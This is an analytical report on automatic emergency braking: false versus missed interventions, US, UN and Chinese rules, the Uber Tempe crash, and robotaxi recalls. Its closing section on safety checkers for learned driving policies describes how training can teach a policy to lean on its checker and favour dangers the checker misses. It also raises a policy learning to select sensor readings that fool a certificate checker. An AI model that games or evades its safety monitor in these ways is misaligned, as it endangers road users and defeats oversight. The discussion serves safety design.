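For f, the field study of Cadillacs gives only upper limits, because its counts include correct interventions.

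| Events counted as false | f per million miles | h must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Any automatic braking or added brake force | 104 | 0.3% |
| Only those above 10 mph that lasted at least 0.16 seconds | 31 | 1% |
| Only full automatic braking | 0.5 | 65% |

No one seems to have measured h directly. The investigations of passenger-car AEB found 0.5 to 2.4 crashes per 100 reports, which is probably much too high for the average false intervention. Most of the events in the first two rows were too mild for a driver to complain about, so their h should be far lower than these figures, which would otherwise leave those rows in doubt. The complaints are a better match for the last row, and even 2.4% is far below 65%.

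We can also check this by estimating f × h as a whole. Every rear-end crash involves a striking car and a struck car, so r is roughly the rate for both. If AEB makes a car more likely to be struck from behind by a proportion s, it causes s × r crashes, and the break-even condition becomes m > s. Even if s were the 20% in Cicchino's 2017 study, which would lower m to 39%, AEB would still prevent about twice as many crashes as it caused. The AEB sold so far therefore passes the test fairly comfortably, though we can't tell from this whether a more sensitive version would be better or worse.

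### Allowing for severity

Crashes differ in how much harm they do. If S_p is the average harm in a crash that AEB prevents and S_c the average harm in one that it causes, the condition becomes

m × r × S_p > f × h × S_c

If a car brakes falsely and loses 5 mph, a driver behind who was travelling at the same speed and doesn't accelerate can hit it at a closing speed of at most 5 mph. Hard braking is more dangerous. If the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the closing speed reaches 20 mph and stays there until the first car stops.

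NHTSA (2024), in its reply to carmakers' petitions against the new American standard, gives injury risks for rear-end collisions by closing speed. At 10 mph, the chance of a minor injury is 21.9%, of a moderate one 0.9%, of a serious one 0.7% and of death 0.1%. In 2019, rear-end crashes caused 26 injuries and 0.08 deaths per 100 crashes. A collision at 10 mph thus seems about as harmful as the average rear-end crash, which would make S_p and S_c roughly equal. That is surprising for such a slow collision, and NHTSA warns that its low-speed injury data give some implausible results.

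Engineers can also soften the trade-off by making the system brake lightly on weak evidence and fully only when the evidence is stronger. The system can then act early without causing severe crashes when it brakes unnecessarily.

### The voluntary commitment

The first American agreement on AEB called for very little braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have now kept a promise they made to IIHS and NHTSA in 2016. They agreed to fit AEB to at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans, first for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and then for those up to 10,000. IIHS announced in December 2026 that Stellantis had completed the commitment by fitting AEB to all its heavier models built in the year to August.

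To count, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. It also had to warn the driver in time. The conditions IIHS describes don't include a test for false braking.

A car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 9 m/s² slows by 10 mph in half a second, over a distance of 4.5 metres. By the earlier formula, a driver at that speed can no longer steer around a car-sized obstacle once it is within about 8 metres. A carmaker could therefore keep the promise with a system that waited until the driver could no longer avoid the collision by steering or braking, and that hardly ever interrupted a capable driver. The collision at 15 mph would still have 64% less energy than one at 25 mph.

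The commitment's weakness is that, as NHTSA points out, the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur at speeds above 25 mph. Many current systems do much better than the commitment requires, and IIHS partly credits its own newer tests for this.

### What FMVSS 127 demands

FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, shifts the balance far towards preventing missed braking. AEB must operate at speeds from 6.2 to 90.1 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 45.3 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the target. Pedestrian tests take place in daylight and darkness.

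The top speed is slightly less demanding than it sounds. In NHTSA's 2023 proposal, most of which the final rule adopted, the limit was 62 mph for tests in which someone also presses the brake pedal and 50 mph for tests with no manual braking. A driver's braking is good evidence that the threat is real, so a system can respond with less risk of a false intervention. But even at 50 mph, a car needs about 27 metres to stop, while a driver could still steer clear from 17 metres away.

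Boigon (2024), in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*, describes the two tests for false activation. The car must drive over a steel trench plate, and between two parked vehicles, without braking for them. Trench plates cover holes in the road during construction work, and radar can mistake them for obstacles. The second test shows whether the system can recognise that the gap between the parked vehicles is clear. The car approaches at 50 mph in both tests and fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver, so milder false braking can pass.

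NHTSA says it chose these scenarios because it believes they are the most common and because they are known to be difficult for current systems. It admits that they are "certainly not comprehensive". They leave out overpasses, shadows, objects beside a bend, and a car ahead that is about to turn off the road. Two short tests also cannot establish how often a car brakes falsely. To show with 95% confidence that it does so fewer than 10 times per million miles, engineers would need to drive it about 300,000 miles in ordinary traffic without a false intervention.

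NHTSA also considered replacing the false-activation tests with a requirement that carmakers document that they followed a recognised design process, or that cars store data. Neither is among the rule's four main requirements. Stored data on each activation would have been especially useful because it could have helped to supply the missing value of f.

The tests give carmakers a stronger incentive to prevent missed braking than false braking. A model that touches the target in a test can't legally go on sale, but false braking on the road may lead to a recall some years later.

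### Rules in Europe and China

UN Regulation 152 allows more missed interventions. Its tests run at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and a car must avoid hitting a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h. At higher speeds, it may collide if it has slowed enough, for example from 60 km/h to 35 km/h.

These limits leave room for the driver to steer. In the earlier calculation, a car travelling at 60 km/h that braked only once the driver could no longer steer clear would hit the target at 25 km/h, assuming its brakes acted instantly. It would pass the UN test but fail the American one. The UN rule also allows a limited number of failed runs. It requires carmakers to design the system to avoid braking when there is no risk of a collision, and to demonstrate this to the technical service.

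China is replacing its voluntary standard for AEB in passenger cars with a compulsory one for light vehicles, GB 39901-2025, which takes effect in January 2028. The voluntary standard already had tests for false reactions, including one with a steel plate in the lane, so China's approach to false braking looks similar to the American one.

### The carmakers' petition

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. Toyota and Volkswagen also filed petitions. Boigon lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis and the parts supplier Bosch among the critics, although Bosch told her it supports the rule and mainly doubts the no-contact requirement for pedestrians. IIHS, AAA and two sensor makers, Adasky and Luminar, supported the requirement. Both the sensor makers and the carmakers had a commercial interest.

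The carmakers mainly argue that a system has to predict further ahead to avoid contact at higher speeds, and so will be wrong more often. Toyota added that better software can account for bends and parked cars but can't determine what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction on their own after the car has started to brake. The Alliance also presented a simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, in which the car has to respond within 0.35 seconds. A driver following the car could not react that fast and might hit it.

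The simulation shows why braking can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that false braking will become more common. NHTSA called the petitioners' claims "largely speculative" because the petitioners had no data on how often false interventions would occur under the rule. The agency had no such data either, and assumed in its analysis that cars built to the new standard will brake falsely as often as current ones. It argues that well-designed systems can avoid false braking by using several sensors and checking the threat repeatedly as the car approaches.

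Both sides could be right under different conditions. If sensors stay the same, the threshold has to fall and false interventions will rise, as the carmakers predict. If sensors improve enough, false interventions need not rise. NHTSA cites IIHS tests at 70 km/h (43 mph) in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. Carmakers could have achieved this by fitting better sensors or just by lowering the threshold, and there is no way to tell which from the test results without the same vehicles' false-braking rates.

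NHTSA also argues that extra false braking is unlikely to make the rule's costs exceed its benefits, because the benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs. For that to happen, the added harm would have to cancel at least 94% of the benefits. But this would not take a very large rise in crashes. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Rear-end crashes killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000 in 2019. If extra false braking caused crashes of average severity, a 4% rise in rear-end crashes would cancel the benefit in injuries, although it would take a 20% rise to cancel the benefit in lives.

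A 4% rise is about 93,000 extra crashes a year, or one per 35 million miles. If 1% of false interventions cause a crash, that rise would require one extra false intervention per 350,000 miles, or about one every 30 years for a typical car. If 0.1% do, it would require one per 35,000 miles, or about one every three years. So the carmakers' concern is plausible, though they haven't shown that such an increase will happen.

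### Margins and low-speed contact

The carmakers also objected to the requirement that a car succeed in every run. They asked NHTSA to pass a vehicle that avoids contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. A car that succeeds in 95% of runs would almost always pass that test, but has only a 70% chance of succeeding in all seven. To pass the stricter test as reliably, a car could fail only about one run in 1,800. The simplest way to gain that reliability is to brake earlier than necessary.

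NHTSA refused, replying that carmakers control how much their own vehicles vary and that the rule doesn't specify when braking must start. The Alliance had pointed out that in low-speed tests of three vehicles, the time to collision at which braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If it varied as much at 50 mph, a car that braked 0.15 seconds too late would travel an extra 3.4 metres before slowing and hit the target at about 17 mph. A carmaker would need to build in at least 0.15 seconds of margin.

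Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h (6.2 mph). This would help less than they suggest. A car braking at 9 m/s² needs only 0.43 metres to slow from 10 km/h to a stop, so it could start braking only that much later. At 50 mph, it travels that distance in about 0.02 seconds, which is too little time to improve the prediction much or to absorb the variation in timing.

The harm from the concession would also be fairly small, though not negligible. NHTSA calculates that allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death. It values the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian AEB under the rule. A 0.4% rise in rear-end crashes would injure as many people. NHTSA's refusal seems reasonable, because the concession would give up a known benefit for a probably tiny reduction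 in false braking.

### Leaving false braking to recalls

To address false braking, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls rather than writing more tests. The agency told Boigon in 2024 that it had opened 12 investigations into AEB since 2014, seven of them still active, and that there had been 28 recalls involving forward collision avoidance.

The Alliance considers this unfair, since a carmaker could face a recall for a side effect of complying with the rule. It compares AEB to early airbags, which injured some people because the standard required them to inflate so forcefully. NHTSA eventually changed that standard. NHTSA rejects the comparison because the force was inherent in those airbags, while nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake for an object that isn't there. It thinks airbag inflators that ruptured because of poor engineering are a better comparison.

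NHTSA is right that false braking has too many causes for a fixed set of tests to cover, and investigators can look at each case in detail. But a recall comes only after drivers have had the problem and complained, and it can take years. Honda's software update for the CR-V and Accord came more than four years after NHTSA began investigating them. Investigators are also better at finding one unusually bad model than at noticing the small rise in false braking across every make that carmakers predict.

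### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

NHTSA's reply of November 2024 clarified some requirements but left the rule largely unchanged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on January 17. According to the National Law Review, the Department of Transportation asked the court in February 2025 to pause the case while the department reviewed the rule, and the court agreed. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing to propose a later deadline. The court has not ruled on whether the carmakers are right.

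On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline remains the law unless NHTSA adopts the change. The public has 60 days from formal publication to comment.

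The agency's reason is that, in preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, NHTSA had argued that the rule was achievable because one car, priced below the average new vehicle, avoided contact in nearly all of its tests. The only exceptions were three of five runs behind a braking car, in which it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. These findings are compatible, since one good car doesn't show that every manufacturer can do the same. In its notice, as quoted by Land Line, NHTSA worries that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them.

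Safety advocates want to keep the original date. Chase (2026), who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* and notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That is weak evidence that those cars could meet the rule, because even a system that only takes 10 mph off a low-speed collision counts towards the 90%. Her argument about time is stronger, because carmakers had more than five years to comply and still have almost three. She also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which use automatic braking too.

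The two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths if the estimate of 362 lives saved a year refers to the lifetime effect of one year's new vehicles, as such estimates from NHTSA usually do. The real number would be lower because many carmakers will improve their systems anyway. The delay would also avoid any harm caused by carmakers lowering their thresholds to meet the deadline, but nobody has estimated that harm.

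NHTSA is now asking for data it lacked in 2024 on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The Cadillac study covered nearly 12 million miles, but two studies of that size could not reliably detect one extra false intervention per 350,000 miles. Two groups of about 3,000 cars, one with current AEB and one with AEB that meets the new standard, could probably detect it in a year. The cars would also need to record video.

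## What carries over to supervising a learned driving policy?

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted AEB that could detect pedestrians, but AEB was off because Uber's software was driving. The crash is a rare opportunity to examine what a production safety checker would have done for an automated driver.

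### The AEB that Uber switched off

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a street-lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it, away from any crosswalk. The table compares what Uber's software did with what Volvo's systems did in a later simulation.

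| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Volvo's systems, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects her and classes her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that a bicycle will stay in the next lane | Warning sounds |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | |
| 1.4 | | AEB brakes |
| 1.2 | Finds that steering will no longer work, and pauses | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | |

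The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it was worried about false alarms. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision would take unusually hard or sudden braking, and it gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the human operator time to take over. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would only slow gently. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the 39 mph impact.

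A limit on how quickly braking could build up may have mattered as much as the pause. Uber allowed deceleration to rise by at most 5 m/s² each second, up to 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from the woman, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

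Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching off the car's own AEB. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system if both sent it braking commands. This second reason is Kopetz's problem of two controllers sharing one set of brakes, except that here both controllers were computers.

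Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, varying her walking speed and angle. AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, so it did not have to stop completely.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and its results look slightly optimistic. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system could slow the car by up to 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, which would have left it travelling at about 15 mph in this case. A test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, is more convincing because it used a real XC90 and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. AEB would probably have saved the woman's life.

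Uber solved both technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command would take priority in which circumstances. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's warning and AEB stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber also removed the pause, let the software brake hard to make a crash less severe, and had it keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object.

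Uber reported that removing the pause had not caused more false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph. The Tempe crash is also an imperfect guide to supervising a learned driving policy, because several of the failures came from rules that engineers had written, such as the pause and the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks.

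### When the driver and the checker miss the same thing

AEB roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, probably mainly because its radar still detects obstacles when the driver looks away from the road. Texting and radar errors at overpasses have unrelated causes, so the driver and AEB often catch each other's mistakes. A learned policy doesn't look away from the road, and its failures are more likely to come from darkness, glare, odd-looking objects or a wrong prediction of what someone will do next. Some of these also impair AEB, so we can't assume that AEB would give a learned policy the 49% reduction in crashes that PARTS measured for human drivers.

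Suppose that a policy mishandles 1% of dangerous situations and that a checker misses 10% of them. If p and q are these two probabilities and ρ is the correlation between the failures, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Out of 100,000 dangerous situations, the policy alone would crash in 1,000. With the checker, the results are:

| Correlation between failures | Crashes | Share of crashes prevented |
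|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 249 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 398 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 697 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 995 | Less than 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 quadruples the number of crashes. The checker catches 90% of all dangerous situations in every row, so a track test of the checker alone would not reveal the difference. Developers would have to test the checker on the situations that their policy gets wrong.

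Engineers often start by assuming independent failures, as in the first row. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, calculates the reliability of a two-module system by multiplying the modules' probabilities of failure. If each module fails 1% of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 times. This formula is correct if the failures are independent, and the paper's design gives the backup controller its own sensors of several types to try to make them more so.

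In a summary of reports on test drives, the human driver initiated 89% of the disengagements from automated driving and the automated system initiated 11%. The most common cause was an error in predicting what would happen next. Test drivers are cautious and presumably sometimes take over unnecessarily, but the figures suggest that a checker should not depend on the main system to detect its own mistakes.

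In Tempe, the two systems' failures were probably only weakly correlated. Uber's sensors detected the woman in good time, but its software misclassified her and predicted her path incorrectly. Volvo's AEB had its own sensors and software, so those mistakes did not affect it. If neither system's sensors could have detected her, adding AEB would have helped much less.

### Safer driving leaves less room for false braking

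By the earlier break-even condition, m × r > f × h, a checker for a human driver does more good than harm if h, the chance that a false intervention causes a crash, is below 3%. If a learned policy crashes a fifth as often as a person, r falls from 0.6 to 0.12 crashes per million miles and the limit on h falls to 0.6%.

The best threshold also changes. With a human driver and h at 0.3%, the low threshold in the earlier example prevented 0.47 crashes per million miles and caused 0.30. With the safer policy, it would still cause 0.30 but prevent only 0.09, so a setting that was worthwhile for human drivers would cause about three times as many crashes as it prevented.

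A fivefold reduction in crashes may be realistic for some kinds of driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Reducing r by 91% would lower the limit on h to 0.27%.

That calculation is only an illustration, because Waymo's measured rate already reflects any safety layers its cars have, while r is the rate without a checker, which could be higher. But the few crashes that a good policy still has may be unusually hard to prevent, and the checker might prevent fewer than half of them. If m fell to 20% while r was 0.12, the limit would be 0.24%.

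A good policy could also reduce f, the rate of false interventions. In the truck study by Grove's team, unneeded braking for real objects usually followed something the driver had done. A policy that keeps longer gaps and approaches stopped traffic gently would give the checker fewer ambiguous situations. If f fell fivefold along with r, the limit on h would stay at 3%. Developers can't tell from the crash rate alone whether false interventions have become a bigger problem, so they need to log how often the checker acts with each new version of the policy.

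### Nobody to press the accelerator

When Tesla's driving features braked without good reason, drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so the braking continues until the software releases the brakes. Two American inquiries into robotaxis give some idea of the consequences.

The first concerned Cruise, which General Motors owned. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and 7,632 times that Cruise's software braked hard. The agency found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Cruise issued a recall in August 2024 and updated the software.

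These figures come closer to measuring h than complaints do, because they include hard braking that had no consequences. Ten crashes in 7,632 events is 0.13%. But NHTSA counted every event above certain thresholds, including appropriate braking, so the true value of h could be above or below the limit for the safer policy in the example. If only a fifth of the events were unnecessary and these led to all ten crashes, h would be about 0.66%, slightly over that limit.

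Cruise's recall notice lists three possible causes. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, its sensors could lose precision when a follower was very near, or it could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. The first two suggest a drawback to having a checker look behind before it brakes. Tracking the traffic behind can prevent some rear-end crashes, but it also adds a source of error.

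Cruise disputed the need for a recall. According to Carscoops, which cites The Verge, the company gave NHTSA data showing that human drivers brake unexpectedly more often than its robotaxis did. Even if that is true, the cars could still have had a fault worth fixing.

The second inquiry, into Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, began after two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of its vehicles (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers 258 vehicles and attributes four collisions partly to their braking. Three of those collisions involved injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software might have "reacted over-cautiously" or wrongly anticipated a collision. It had released a software update before filing the recall in March 2025.

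In the two crashes that prompted the inquiry, Zoox's vehicles braked in response to another road user, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1*. These cases resemble the middle category in the truck study, where there was a real object but no need to brake. Better detection would not have prevented such errors, because the software had to judge what the other person was about to do.

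These crashes are far more common per vehicle than those in the AEB investigations. Cruise had 8.4 per 1,000 vehicles and Zoox had 15.5, while the passenger cars with AEB complaints had between 0.010 and 0.016. Much of the gap must arise because robotaxis spend all day in city traffic and their operators are required to report crashes to NHTSA, whereas most car owners never complain. The robotaxi braking also came from the main driving software, which is the complex controller, so it can't show how often a separate checker would brake falsely.

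Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, thinks phantom braking is widespread. *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, by Cummings and Bauchwitz, examines crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that in nearly half of more than 200 crashes, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these rear-end crashes to phantom braking and says a car that slows suddenly for no reason catches human drivers off guard.

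Rear-end strikes by other vehicles can make up a high share of robotaxis' crashes even if robotaxis are hit from behind less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and were rear-ended 40% less often. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and were rear-ended in 25 of them, Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes over the same distance and be rear-ended in 15. That share is 47%, close to the one Cummings found.

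The two studies cover different companies and count different crashes, so the match may be partly luck. The 40% is also uncertain because it depends on a judgment about which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies report many tiny bumps that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and kept only the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported. If they excluded too many minor rear-end crashes, Waymo's advantage is smaller than they estimate. A car that does well on average could also still brake needlessly at times.

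The evidence is worse for Cruise and Zoox than for Waymo. Cummings's crash rates are also higher for those two companies, at up to 3,000 and 4,000 crashes per 100 million miles compared with about 1,000 for Waymo, though Land Line warns that the comparisons are not statistically significant. Robotaxi braking in general may be less of a problem than Cummings suggests, but particular versions of the software have clearly caused harm.

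Engineers could let the policy cancel an intervention, as a driver can. But a policy would often do this when it had failed to recognise the danger. In Volvo's simulation, AEB started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. At that moment Uber's software still planned to steer around the woman, and it did not detect that this plan would fail until 0.2 seconds later. The software might well have cancelled the braking if it had been able to.

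A human driver can make the same mistake, but a person who presses the accelerator often has information that the car lacks. A policy that shares the checker's sensors usually has no extra information. A safer design would let the policy send the checker specific evidence, for example that a truck is close behind, and leave the decision to the checker.

A driver can drive on after a false intervention by ordinary AEB, but a driverless car that has stopped may also need someone to move it. NHTSA's Cruise inquiry looked at vehicles that became immobilised in traffic. None of the cases reviewed led to a crash or injury, but NHTSA concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car was and whether its hazard lights were on.

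### A driver that can learn about its checker

People adapt to safety systems slowly and, as far as the earlier studies can show, only slightly. A learned policy might adapt much more if developers train it with the checker on, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the policy's score.

A policy might get 5 points for squeezing into a small gap, which saves time, and lose 1,000 points for a crash. If the manoeuvre has a 1% chance of causing a crash without a checker, its expected value is 5 − 10 = −5, so the policy learns to avoid it. If a checker prevents 90% of those crashes and its interventions carry no penalty, the expected value becomes 5 − 1 = 4, and the policy learns to squeeze in and rely on the checker. The checker would still prevent most of the crashes, but it would be needed more often.

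Developers can subtract points for each intervention. In this example, a penalty of about 450 points is enough to make the manoeuvre unattractive again. But if the penalty is higher than the 1,000 points lost for a crash, the policy scores better by crashing without triggering the checker than by having the checker prevent the crash. Training could then favour dangers that the checker can't detect, which would increase the correlation in the earlier table. This can happen even if the policy doesn't understand that it has a checker, because it only has to repeat whatever scored well.

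One remedy is to train the policy without the checker and add the checker afterwards, so that the policy can't learn to rely on it. Developers may still pick a version that relies more on the checker if they compare versions by how rarely the car crashes with the checker running. Recording what each version would have done without the checker should reveal this.

Experiments so far give more support to the safety of a learned policy combined with a checker than to any account of how the policy adapts. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, built a Simplex system around a policy that had learned to drive by trial and error. A verified switch chooses between this policy and a fallback controller, which avoids velocities that would lead to a collision. In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the system stayed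 safe without losing performance, even when the policy moved towards danger. This result does not show whether the policy would have driven more carefully by itself.

In the Tempe crash, the driving software was designed to rely on its checker, the human operator. Uber's engineers treated her as the main protection in an emergency and deliberately held back the software's own braking to give her time to act. Their reason was understandable, but the software did less because it had a checker, and she was looking at her phone. Careless training could lead a learned driving policy to rely on its checker in the same way.

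### When the checker is a person

The Uber operator had the same job as the driver of a car with Level 2 automation. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

People are bad at supervising automated driving, and they get worse as the automation improves. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and argues that hardly anyone would be ready to brake at the thousandth. If the car stopped at only half of them, the driver would stay alert or turn the feature off.

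Driver boredom can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose a feature makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of them, which leaves one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 miles. If engineers make the feature ten times more reliable but the driver now misses 10%, the rate is still one per 100,000 miles. Boredom does not affect AEB, which is a good reason to keep it running underneath Level 2 automation.

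In 2024, IIHS and HLDI reported little convincing evidence from Nissan and BMW cars that partial (Level 2) automation prevents crashes beyond those prevented by crash avoidance features such as AEB. PARTS likewise found no clear difference in road departures when lane centring, which is one half of Level 2 automation, was added to lane correction.

These studies compare cars with and without a feature, but drivers use Level 2 automation for only part of their travel, so a moderate benefit or harm while it is switched on might not show up in the average. Still, if software that steers and brakes continuously were as useful for safety as AEB, we would expect to see a larger effect by now. The most likely explanation is that AEB already prevents many of the same crashes, and that drivers pay less attention when the car does more of the driving.

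Koopman recommends cameras that watch the driver and a car that slows down or stops safely if the driver does not respond. After the Tempe crash, Uber similarly put a second person in each test car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Both approaches add a checker over the human checker, which may be sensible with people but implies that they can't do the job unaided.

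### A checker that need not understand the driver

A learned policy may have millions of parameters that nobody can interpret, but a checker can ignore all of them. NASA's braking proof, for example, used only the untrusted controller's acceleration limit. Forrai and colleagues regard this separation as one of the main benefits of the approach, because engineers can design and verify the backup controller without reference to the main one. They can then replace the main controller without recertifying the whole system.

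The same paper gives a formula for the gap that a car must keep from the vehicle ahead:

d = d_min + vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead and t is the reaction time. The formula is for the worst case, in which the car accelerates at its maximum rate a during the reaction time and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at c. The minimum distance d_min is the gap that should remain after braking.

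Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, with a at 3 m/s², b at 6 m/s², c at 9 m/s² and d_min at 2 metres. If the checker reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car needs a gap of about 14 metres. If the car relied on a person who took a full second to react, it would need about 30 metres. A checker can enforce the shorter gap using a few measurements, whatever action the policy proposes.

Replacing the human driver with a learned policy also removes one of the main reasons for AEB to brake late, which is that drivers who resent being interrupted may switch the system off. Developers can also train the policy to keep the required gap, so that the checker rarely has to act. The checker can then take over while the car is still in a recoverable state, as in the textbook Simplex design. False braking would still affect passengers and the traffic behind, so the checker should still avoid braking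 unnecessarily.

The strongest objection is that a checker with few errors would be about as hard to verify as the main controller, which would remove the advantage of using a simple checker. In *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues point out that the checker must tell a running pedestrian from a plastic bag in the wind, and must know where the lanes are. They argue that it needs perception as sophisticated as the main controller's to keep both missed hazards and false alarms rare.

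Their solution is to make the main controller give the checker evidence that its planned action is safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, the nearest vehicle is 100 metres ahead, and the main controller plans to speed up to 20 m/s. It sends the checker a certificate containing the car's speed and a few readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, which show that the road is clear for 100 metres. The speed unit and the lidar digitally sign their own readings so that the main controller can't alter them. At 20 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car can stop within 40 metres, so the checker allows the change, but it would brake if the evidence failed its checks.

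As in Sha's sorting example, checking the evidence takes less work than producing it. Requiring evidence also helps with correlated failures, because a policy that has overlooked an obstacle may be unable to produce readings showing that the road is clear. But the protection is incomplete. In Jackson and colleagues' example of a trailer loaded with pipes, the trailer looks further away than it is if the chosen laser readings happen to pass through the pipes. A policy trained to get its certificates accepted might learn to select such readings, although Jackson and colleagues raise this danger only for a main controller that an attacker has taken over.

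Cameras are a bigger problem, since no small set of pixels proves that a road is clear. A car that relies on cameras alone, as Teslas do, would need another source of evidence. Jackson and colleagues tested their design only in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale model car.

The objection is weaker if the checker is only meant to prevent some crashes. Production AEB prevents about half of human drivers' front-to-rear crashes, even though it cannot interpret a whole street scene. A checker for a learned policy could likewise respond only to large objects directly ahead and leave the harder judgements to the policy. It could catch some of the policy's worst mistakes with a low rate of false braking, though it would not guarantee safety.

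Carmakers have begun to sell combinations of this kind. In January 2026 Nvidia, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, presented a design in which a learned system does most of the driving while a conventional, rule-based system runs in parallel as a safeguard. The car has Level 2 automation, so the human driver is also a checker. The driver makes the pairing safer but harder to evaluate, because a low crash rate could be due to the learned system, the conventional one or the driver. To judge the conventional system, outsiders would need to know how often it overrules the learned one, how often it is right to do so, and how many of the learned system's mistakes it misses.
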